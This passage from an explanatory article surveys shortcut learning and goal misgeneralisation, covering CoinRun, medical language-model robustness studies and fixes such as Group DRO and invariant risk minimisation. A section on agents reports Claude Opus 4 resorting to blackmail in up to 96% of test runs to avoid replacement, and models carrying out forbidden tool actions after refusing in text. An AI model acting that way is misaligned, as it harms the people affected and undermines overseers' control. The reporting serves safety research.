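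But the assumption has to hold for the new patient, so the theorem moves the generalisation problem from the policy to the predictor. This can still help, because engineers can check predictions against later measurements, and the predictor adapts to each patient. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. They also switch off the predictive check between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there made the filter overreact. The policy therefore acts without this check in part of the range nearest to low blood sugar.

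### The right skills for the wrong goal

The diabetes policies performed worse on new patients. A controller can also keep all its skill in a new environment but use it to reach the wrong outcome. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through computer-generated levels. The only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places. The trained agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin.

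In every training level, the agent earned the same reward for reaching the coin as for reaching the right-hand end, so a held-out test could not have distinguished the two goals. Shape and location had likewise fitted the stars and moons equally well.

Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a failure of capability, in which an agent in a new environment stops doing anything effective. A robot that moves competently towards the wrong place can do more damage than one that freezes or falls over. The failure may also be harder to notice, because an observer can take the robot's competence as a sign that it is working.

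The school-bus failure outwardly resembles the CoinRun failure, because the cars drove smoothly past the bus, but the aims had different origins. Waymo's engineers deliberately included the aim of not blocking buses, and the software applied it at the wrong time, whereas the aim of running to the right in CoinRun came from training without anyone choosing it.

Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often. Running to the end was not enough to earn the reward in those levels, so they worked like the minority cases that contradict a shortcut in image data. This fix requires designers to know which two goals to separate, and the confusion was less obvious in another of the experiments. An agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was always useful. When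 Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

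## Evidence from language models

Developers can't test a general-purpose language model on a random sample of its future tasks, because nobody knows what people will use it for. They train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and then to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The same model may later answer patients' messages, read scans and operate software. In these uses, an irrelevant feature can be a typing error, a patient's tone or the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. The scenario changes when a model trained for safety only on conversations starts to carry out actions.

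### Medical questions without the pictures

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), each with a short case description and at least one medical image. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.89% on 743 questions with the images and 67.56% without them. On questions from another journal, JAMA, its score fell less, from 86.59% to 82.91%.

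These scores don't show that GPT-5 ignores images. A doctor could also make a good guess from some case descriptions alone. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk, where the wording and the options favour "gray" even without the picture. A model may therefore answer correctly without the image mainly because the question makes the answer easy to guess.

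Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer from the text alone. Some ask for little more than the diagnosis. Guessing would give a score of 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. The score without images is what a model would get by answering 22% of the questions correctly and guessing the rest.

The answer options seem to be part of the explanation. The researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should make any question easier. With the images, GPT-5's score rose to 90.9%. Without the images, it fell to 20%, so the original set of options must have been the cue. The model may have seen the questions in training, since many are online, and recognised them by their options. Or it may have inferred the right option from the wrong ones, which were chosen to resemble it. The experiment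 can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Another test took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 evidently used the new image in about half the cases. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

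The tests show that a high score on these questions is weak evidence of skill at reading medical images. They also expose a safety problem, because a scan could realistically be missing in a hospital, and a model should then decline to diagnose. GPT-4o, an older model, usually did decline, and so scored 3.4% on the 175 questions. The prompts told the models to reply only with one of the options, so the test penalised caution. A doctor also cannot rely on a model's explanation to tell whether it used the image. Gu and colleagues found correct answers whose explanations described findings in images the model had never received.

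### Typing errors and a dramatic tone

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 61 questions written by GPT-4 as if from cancer patients, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They changed each question in nine ways that should not affect the medical advice, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks. They asked four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician or receive further resources such as a test.

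Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the same question. After this correction, typing errors changed the advice on managing at home in 7.0% of cases, extra spaces in 6.4% and capital letters throughout in 5.4%. The largest effect, 12.9%, came from more dramatic, "colourful" language. This language also raised the rate at which models wrongly switched to recommending home care for patients who needed more care by 5.9 percentage points.

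Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so corrections must have roughly balanced the new mistakes. But in a separate test with 1,333 cases and simulated conversations, typing errors lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 6.5 percentage points in conversations with several turns, and extra spaces lowered it by 9.1.

The results for typing errors and spaces are more convincing than those for tone, because a simple program inserted the errors and spaces, while a small language model rewrote the messages in a colourful style. The rewriting made the messages 10% to 15% longer and may have altered their content. The same model also sorted all the answers into the three kinds of advice.

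*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or the style of the language differed. The comparison with clinicians matters because it might be reasonable for a dramatic tone to affect a model's decision if it affects doctors' decisions too.

### Newer models and contradictory patients

Leading models from late 2025 handled informal wording well. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max on newly written cases, each in a clean version and a version closer to how patients talk. In one set of 40 cases, the model had to name the most urgent problem. One patient, for instance, worries at length about hair loss and mentions a sudden chest pain in passing.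 Each of the four models got 39 of the 40 clean cases right and reversed only two of those judgements in the version closer to patient speech.

They did worse when the patient's account conflicted with the medical findings, for example, when a patient denies drinking but blood tests point to alcohol-related liver damage. The table shows the results for 40 such cases.

| Model | Right on the clean version | Of these, reversed | Wrong at first, then right | Right on the patient's version |
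|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 (27%) | 5 | 29 |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 (6%) | 6 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 (10%) | 0 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 (15%) | 0 | 34 |

In one passage, Shen and colleagues report that GPT-5 reversed 9 of 40 judgements, which would be 22.5%. Their rate of 27.3% is the right one for correctness preservation, because it counts only the 33 judgements that were initially correct and so could be lost. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each finished with four fewer correct answers, but GPT-5 reversed more than twice as many correct judgements.

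Shen and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made GPT-5 too agreeable, so that it gives in to what the patient claims, but they didn't test this. Part of the effect may simply come from a harder task rather than from the patient's manner. In the example pair they publish for this set, the clean version states that the patient's blurred vision and itching may be complications of diabetes. In the other version, the patient mentions the symptoms but blames them on age, which leaves more for the model to work out.

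Extra medical training did not help in this study. Qwen3-8B reversed 9 of its 33 correct judgements on the contradictory cases, while a version trained further on medical text reversed 14 of 28. This result comes from one training run of one small model, but it is a reason not to assume that a specialised model is safer.

### When the shape of a sentence stands in for its subject

The grammar of a question can affect a model's answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If questions about geography mostly follow one template in the training data, a model can learn to associate that template with geography. In one example, a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template as "Where is Paris located?"

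To study this in a controlled setting, the researchers further trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, had a single template. The sentences stated only that two things were connected, so the template was the only hint about the subject. The researchers then tested the models on the same facts with either the usual template or one from a different subject.

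| Wording, largest model (13 billion parameters) | Usual template | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words of opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The model had learned the facts, but its accuracy more than halved when the facts appeared in the wrong kind of sentence. It also gave the trained answer just as often when the wording had the opposite meaning. Larger models were no less affected. But random words usually stopped the model from answering, so the Paris example is more extreme than the typical result.

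The evidence for models already in use is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o classified the sentiment of tweets after they had replaced words with synonyms. Its accuracy was 69% with familiar templates and 36% with others. But they couldn't look up which templates GPT-4o had trained on, so they counted a template as familiar for a given tweet if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it had answered incorrectly. That rule almost guarantees a gap between the groups, whatever caused the original mistakes. The study also did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

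### Testing whether a cue causes the decision

The OLMo experiment worked because the researchers had planted the cue. In ordinary training data, nobody knows in advance which cues to look for, and a cue that predicts the right answer in the data may not influence the network. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated method that handles both problems for text classifiers.

Their main example is a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. UNMASK looks for cues of this kind and tests them in four steps:

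1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program runs every pattern on the data and keeps those that go along with a particular label, provided that the association also holds in a second part of the data.
3. It then looks at examples where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. A classifier that relies on "never" will predict "contradiction" too often here.
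4. A language model edits the cue out of the text with as few changes as possible. The code checks that the cue has gone, and a second language model checks that the correct answer is still the same.

The last step is the intervention. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the cue's label y, the effect of the edit is

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text).

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the cue if the average Δp is negative, larger in magnitude than a small threshold, and statistically significant.

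Of the ten cues that passed the statistical checks, the intervention confirmed nine for a classifier built on BERT and six for one built on RoBERTa, two small language models from before the chatbot era. Both classifiers were trained on the same data, so a list of correlations in that data would not have revealed the difference. One of the strongest correlations, with an odds ratio of about 10, had no confirmed effect on either classifier. On film reviews, where words such as "awful" are legitimate evidence of a bad review, the method confirmed none of the 13 cues it could test.

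The method can't find a cue that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as a general tone. An edit may also change more than the cue. In a check of 100 accepted edits, six had altered the correct answer. When several cues occur in one text, the editor removes them together, so Δp can overstate the effect of each. Ravuru and Srivastava have not yet run the intervention on a large general-purpose model.

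The first two steps were run on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In its safety section, the presence of an apologetic refusal was enough to identify the preferred answer. If training data share this pattern, a model could learn what a refusal sounds like without learning to avoid the harm.

### Refusing in words, acting anyway

The difference matters once a model becomes an agent, which can act through tools, for example by sending a payment or opening a patient's record. The model does this by writing a command, called a tool call, that other software carries out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a harmful request in their text but carried it out through tool calls. They found 219 such cases even with added safety instructions.

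Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in conversation fails to carry over. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and put each one to five open models, once as plain chat and once with tools available. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data or leaving out a required approval. Their main measure is

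(requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden action with tools) / (all requests refused in chat).

It counts only requests that the model handled correctly before the change, like the share of reversed judgements in the medical test. The first two columns below cover all 384 harmful requests per model. The last two show how the failure rate depends on the model's standing instructions.

| Model | Refused in chat | Refusals that failed with tools | Failed, neutral instructions | Failed, safety reminders |
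|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen3 and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen3's refusals failed more than twice as often once it had tools. Safety reminders helped every model, and Gemma the most. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and took a forbidden action every time it did.

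Some of the gap may come from phrasing, because the version of each request with tools named the tool to use. The program also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless requests, too few to explain most of the failures. The five models are all open and either fairly small or older, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity for harmful and harmless chat requests and took the average difference as a "refusal direction". In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activity predicted forbidden actions. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of these actions, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all rather than by making it use them safely, so a weakened refusal signal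 is only part of the explanation for the forbidden actions.

### Safety training for agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced a similar failure to its training data. In one of its tests, a model managing a company's email discovers that the company may replace it and has the opportunity to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Like the agent that ran past the coin, it kept its skills in the new situation but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

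Anthropic now thinks that such behaviour came mainly from a gap in its training data, though it also considered whether training had rewarded the behaviour. For the Claude 4 models, the great majority of the data meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for conversation.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, meaning that it never resorted to blackmail. In the training examples that Anthropic settled on, the user rather than the model faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The perfect score is therefore better evidence of generalisation than it would be if the models had been trained on near-copies of the email scenario. The test covers only one family of situations, though Anthropic also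 reports improvements in its wider automated assessment.

Training on tool use may not always be necessary. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers added a stage called midtraining before the final safety training. After midtraining, safety training on conversations with a single question and answer also improved behaviour in the email test.

Safe behaviour can be fairly durable once agents have learned it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the safety gains survived later training for helpfulness. The paper's hypothesis had been that this training would undo most of the gains, as earlier work had found for chat.

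Safe behaviour is harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to complete them. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate a teacher that completes the same tasks but ignores safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The proposed explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. For example, deleting old files is harmless when an agent is clearing temporary storage but disastrous when it is tidying a hospital's archive. If this explanation is right, training on more tasks of the same sort may not be enough, and a model would need to represent tasks internally in a way that makes it easier to work out how to do each one safely.

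## Training networks to ignore what should not matter

Suppose that a pedestrian detector can learn one of two rules. Rule A relies mostly on the painted stripes of a crossing, and rule B on the shape of a person. In 95% of the training frames the stripes agree with the correct answer, because most of the people are on crossings and most of the empty frames show plain road. Rule A is wrong on 1% of this majority and on 60% of the other 5%, while rule B is wrong on 4% and 10% (these figures are invented). Their average errors are

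A: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%

B: 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 10% = 4.3%.

Training that minimises the average error selects rule A, but rule B is better for the worst group because its highest group error is 10%, compared with 60% for rule A. Rule B would also have the lower average error if the minority made up more than about 5.7% of the frames, so giving minority frames slightly more weight would be enough in this example. With real networks, reweighting often isn't enough.

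### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, makes the worst group the target of training. Engineers first label every training case with its group, a combination of the correct answer and the irrelevant feature, such as "pedestrian, no stripes". Training then looks for the network f that minimises

max over groups g of (average loss of f on group g).

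*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the usual algorithm, which trains on all groups at every step but gives more weight to those whose loss has been high so far.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) found that this objective fails on its own for large networks. A large network can fit every training case by following the stripes and memorising the exceptions, like the linear model of Puli and colleagues. Once its average training loss is close to zero, so is the loss of its worst group, which leaves the objective almost no error to reduce. Sagawa and Hashimoto therefore made memorising harder by penalising large weights unusually strongly or by stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task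 and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

### Retraining only the last layer

A method that needs less computation assumes that the network has already learned the relevant features but gives too much weight to the shortcut. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrains only the last layer, on a small dataset with the same number of cases from each group. According to Delzer and Bender, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data was enough to match methods such as Group DRO.

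The assumption holds for the exclusive-or model when the shortcut correlation is fairly weak. When the correlation is strong enough to suppress the true rule, the method can't help much, because the last layer can't give weight to a feature that the earlier layers don't compute.

The balanced set should also contain cases that the network hasn't seen. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the smallest group had only eight training images, so they retrained on 32 images that the network had already seen. The network usually classified all 32 correctly before retraining, which left almost no loss to learn from. The method worked much better with a larger set of 372 ovarian follicle images, which the network initially classified with 81.6% accuracy. Worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%.

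### Changing the examples

Engineers can also change the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Protserov and colleagues did this by pasting surgical tools into random places, but they already knew which shortcut they wanted to remove.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) is meant to find the shortcut as well. An image generator changes each training image just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. Suppose the generator only makes a watermark bolder, and the network switches from "not smiling" to "smiling". The teacher keeps the label "not smiling", and the edited picture joins the training data as a new minority case. CFKD needs no group labels and can work even when the original data contain no minority cases. But it depends on realistic edits and on a teacher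 who can judge them. When CFKD failed on one set of tissue images, Delzer and Bender could not work out why, because they couldn't tell what a good edit should look like.

In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a network without a teacher. Their program looks for the parts of an image whose removal pushes the network towards a competing answer, for example from "goose" to "coot". It blurs or fills in those parts, keeps the label "goose", and trains on both versions, so that the network has to use the remaining evidence. With a CLIP model, they report accuracy gains of 5.7% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 18.0% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. The method makes a network use more cues, but these may include irrelevant ones, such as the pond that is still visible when the goose's head is hidden.

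### Penalising the use of a marked feature

If experts can mark the parts of an image that shouldn't matter, training can penalise a network for using them. A simple version adds to the ordinary loss

λ · (sum over marked pixels i of (∂f/∂xᵢ)²),

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with pixel i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is well suited to a hospital's metal token in the corner of an X-ray. It can't help with the glaucoma networks that may have used the size of the optic disc, because the disc is exactly where a doctor would look. A derivative also measures the effect of very small changes, so a network may still react when the token disappears altogether.

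A variant called RR-ClArC handles features that are not confined to one part of the image, such as a colour cast. Researchers find a direction v in the network's internal activity by comparing images of one class with and without the feature. Training then penalises the square of the rate at which the output changes along v. The related P-ClArC instead removes the part of that activity along v. Both methods need labels that show which images have the feature. Either can damage the network's ability to do its task if v also contains part of the relevant feature, which is likely when only eight minority images are available to estimate v.

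### Modelling the whole input

An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, and can stop learning once a shortcut predicts the answer well. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the whole input given each answer. To classify a new input, it picks the answer y with the highest p(x|y)·p(y). Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from modern image and text generators. The image version adds noise to a picture, predicts that noise once for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the smallest prediction error.

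This method needs no group labels. Li and colleagues also chose all settings by class-balanced validation accuracy, without using knowledge of the shortcuts. The table compares the method with ordinary training and with the best of three correction methods on each task.

| Task | Accuracy measured on | Ordinary | Best correction | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds and land birds | Worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
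| Blond hair (CelebA) | Worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Cancer in tissue (Camelyon17) | New hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | Worst region, later years | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | Worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The large gain on birds is partly due to a weak baseline. Li and colleagues trained every network from scratch, and the ordinary network of Puli and colleagues scored 70.8% on a similar task. The correction methods also had to work without group labels, which some of them normally use. The generative image models had 395 million parameters, against 26 million for the smallest ordinary network, but making the ordinary networks larger didn't help. For the toxic comments, Li and colleagues compared two models with the same design and size, and the generative one scored 61.4% against 35.7% for the other.

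On those comments, it was less accurate on ordinary cases as a result, at 79.8% instead of 90.6%. Li and colleagues also say that running the method, especially the image version, takes an impractical amount of computation. This would matter a great deal in a car, which has to brake quickly.

A simulation shows when this approach stops working. One input followed the correct answer with some scatter, a shortcut agreed with the answer 90% of the time, and about a thousand other inputs were noise. With a scatter of 0.15, a simple generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16 examples, while an ordinary classifier needed thousands. With a scatter of 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data, even though the relevant input alone would have been wrong only about 5% of the time, against 10% for the shortcut. Generative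 classifiers give more weight to inputs that follow the answer more consistently, so they may rely on painted stripes rather than on pedestrians, whose appearance varies more.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does not need a list of irrelevant features either. Engineers only have to record which environment each training case came from, such as the hospital or the city. The idea comes from research on causation. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, observe that a model that predicts an outcome from its causes generally keeps working when other things change, while a model that uses other correlations can go badly wrong. Their method takes data collected under several conditions and keeps every model whose accuracy stays the same across them. With high probability, these include the causal model.

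Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapt this idea to neural networks, and explain it with three linked quantities. Suppose that they are rainfall x₁, the depth of water on a road y, and the number of stranded cars that people report x₂, each measured as a difference from its average:

x₁ = random variation with variance σ²

y = x₁ + noise with variance σ²

x₂ = y + noise with variance 1.

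A network is trained to predict the depth using data from two cities, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives the reports a weight of 15/16 and the rainfall 1/16. The squared error is then one sixteenth of what it would be using rainfall alone, so the reports are useful as long as people keep making them. But if the reporting line breaks down and x₂ stays at zero, the network predicts only a sixteenth of the depth expected from the rainfall.

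Minimising the error in the worse of the two cities doesn't solve this. Arjovsky and colleagues show that it amounts to minimising a weighted average of the cities' errors, and however the cities are weighted, the model still puts more than 90% of its total weight on the reports.

What sets rainfall apart is that its relation to depth is the same in both cities. The best prediction from rainfall alone is y = x₁ in each, whereas the best prediction from reports alone is 0.952·x₂ in one city and 0.976·x₂ in the other. IRM looks for features with the first property. Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an input into features, w the classifier on top of it, and Rₑ the average loss in environment e. IRM tries to

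minimise the sum of Rₑ(w∘Φ) over all e, where w must be the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment separately.

That problem is very hard to solve directly, so the practical version lets Φ produce the prediction itself and multiplies it by a number w, fixed at 1. It minimises

the sum over e of [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

The slope is zero in an environment if making all predictions slightly larger or smaller would not lower the loss there. It can be zero in both cities at once if the model predicts from rainfall, but not if it predicts from reports, because the two cities then need different multipliers.

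Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) by training networks to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a network that used only shape could score at most 75%. They also coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% that a network trained on grey images scored in the test.

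### How many environments it takes

The coloured digits have more environments (two) than irrelevant features (one). *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with E environments and d irrelevant features. The relevant features relate to the answer in the same way in every environment, while the irrelevant features relate to it differently in each. The paper proves that in the linear case, even with unlimited data, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the irrelevant features only if E is greater than d.

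Suppose, for example, that an X-ray has two irrelevant features, the brightness of a metal token and the level of scanner noise, each with the same random scatter. They are linked to the disease with strengths 2 and 1 at one hospital, and 1 and 2 at another. IRM rejects either feature alone because its strength varies, but their sum has a strength of 3 at both hospitals. The same classifier on the sum is therefore the best one at both, and adding the sum to the relevant features lowers the training loss. At a new hospital where both links are reversed, a high sum makes the disease less likely, but the classifier still treats it as a sign of disease.

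A third training hospital with strengths 1 and 0 would rule this out, since the sum has a strength of only 1 there and no other combination is equally strong at all three hospitals. With a third irrelevant feature, three hospitals would again be too few. Real X-rays probably have far more irrelevant features than a study has hospitals. Zech and colleagues, for example, could identify the hospital from most of the 49 regions of an image.

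The correlations that IRM should ignore must also vary between environments. IRM cannot distinguish a cause from a habit that is the same in every environment, such as good surgeons keeping their tools in the safe zone.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a worse failure is possible in non-linear networks. They construct a network that ignores the irrelevant features on nearly all inputs like the training data but uses them almost everywhere else. With many irrelevant features, its IRM penalty is tiny, so it looks like an excellent solution. Yet it can be wrong on more than 97% of cases in an environment where the correlations are reversed. The proof does not show whether training would find such a network. They extend these results to several later variants of IRM, such as one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

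### How the methods compare

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), written by two of IRM's four inventors, tested how much such methods help in practice. It introduced a common test called DomainBed, with seven datasets, each covering several environments, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. Ordinary training, carefully set up, did as well as the best special methods on all seven datasets. Earlier papers had each used their own data, networks and ways of choosing settings, which made their reported gains hard to compare. The 2020 comparison does not cover newer methods, but it is still a good reason to distrust a gain over a badly tuned baseline.

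Delzer and Bender compared five methods under conditions closer to medicine, with few images and very strong shortcuts. They used five tasks:

- the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut
- smiling faces, with the boldness of an added watermark
- blond hair, with gender
- cancer in tissue images, with the colour cast of the hospital
- the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size

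All tasks but the last had 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, 2% of the images in each class contradicted the shortcut. In the other, 2% of one class and half of the other contradicted it. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Methods that need group labels were given correct ones.

| Task | Classes with rare cases | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
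|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Both | 2 | 5 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 88 |
| Square | One | 12 | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 | 78 |
| Smiling | Both | 7 | 34 | 5 | 28 | 33 | 51 |
| Smiling | One | 1 | 2 | 43 | 14 | 65 | 84 |
| Blond | Both | 38 | 36 | 39 | 39 | 56 | 52 |
| Blond | One | 41 | 42 | 43 | 56 | 66 | 68 |
| Tissue | Both | 9 | 23 | 54 | 63 | 69 | 46 |
| Tissue | One | 42 | 61 | 76 | 65 | 55 | 36 |
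| Follicles | Both | 48 | 71 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Average | | 22 | 36 | 48 | 48 | 61 | 63 |

CFKD had the best average, closely followed by RR-ClArC, and retraining the last layer had the worst. But no method was best on every task, and CFKD made the network worse on one of the tissue tasks. Even CFKD's average, 63%, isn't far above the 50% that guessing would give.

CFKD also had an advantage that the ranking doesn't show, because Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data as its teacher instead of a human expert. CFKD could therefore draw on knowledge about minority cases that the other methods had to get from eight images. Bender also co-invented CFKD. The low rankings of last-layer retraining and Group DRO are just as debatable, since last-layer retraining had no fresh images and Group DRO started from a network that had already learned the shortcut. When minority cases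 are this rare, an expert who can judge edited images probably helps more than a better training objective. The study included neither IRM nor generative classifiers.

### Missing labels and too few rare cases

Group DRO, last-layer retraining and both ClArC methods need labels showing which cases contain the irrelevant feature. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* that such labels are often unavailable, ambiguous or expensive. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with SpRAy, a tool that sorts images by which parts influenced the network's decision. It worked well only for the squares. Of 30 unsmiling faces that it grouped as having a bold watermark, only six had one, and its labels were too poor to use for four of the nine datasets. Even the usable labels came mostly from people who inspected plots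 of the groups by hand and knew what they were looking for.

The other obstacle is choosing the settings, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training. Average accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on the worst group, as Dharmasiri and colleagues confirmed with networks trained on different selections of the bird photographs. To choose settings by worst-group accuracy instead, a team needs enough minority cases to measure it, but most of Delzer and Bender's validation sets had only two images per minority group.

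If a validation set has only two images from a minority group, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right on half of the group's cases has a one-in-four chance of getting both images right. If a team tries 20 settings that each produce a network this inaccurate, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both images right is 99.7%. To measure an accuracy near 50% to within 10 percentage points, the team would need about 96 minority images. If these make up 1% of the data, the validation set would need about 9,600 images.

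The results suggest this kind of luck. On one smiling task, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with SpRAy's faulty ones. RR-ClArC, which has many settings to choose, was affected most. With SpRAy's labels for the follicles, choosing its settings by validation accuracy worked about as well as choosing them at random.

### Which features a good result covers

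When a team does have enough labelled cases, a high worst-group accuracy is valuable because it limits the error on any mix of the groups. That error is an average of the groups' errors, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If the minority in the pedestrian example grows from 5% to 50% of the frames, rule A's error rises to 30.5% and rule B's only to 7%. Rule B's error can't exceed 10% in any mix. Robust optimisation extends this kind of reasoning into certificates.

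This holds only while the cases within each group stay the same. The groups in the example differ in whether there are stripes where there is a person. If it starts to snow, the error within every group may change, so the 10% no longer limits the error. A good result is therefore evidence only that the network doesn't depend on the irrelevant features that someone named or varied. The same is true of methods that need no group labels, because researchers still have to test them on groups or environments they know about.

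SpRAy's failures suggest what kinds of irrelevant features a corrected network might still rely on. In the hair-colour pictures, it often sorted the faces by background colour instead of gender, which suggests that the background had also become linked to hair colour in the small sample. In one set of tissue images, it picked out a black bar that happened to appear only on healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the background colour or the bar, so they couldn't test whether any of the corrected networks relied on them.

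## What a bound on error in a new environment must assume

To bound a network's error in an environment that none of the tested groups covers, engineers need a certificate, which is a proof that the error stays within stated limits if certain assumptions hold. At least one of those assumptions must connect the new environment to the old one.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a driving network meets a kind of traffic signal that is absent from its training data, such as a flashing white light. The correct response is to stop in world A and to drive on in world B. The two worlds have the same correct answers in every scenario the training data cover.

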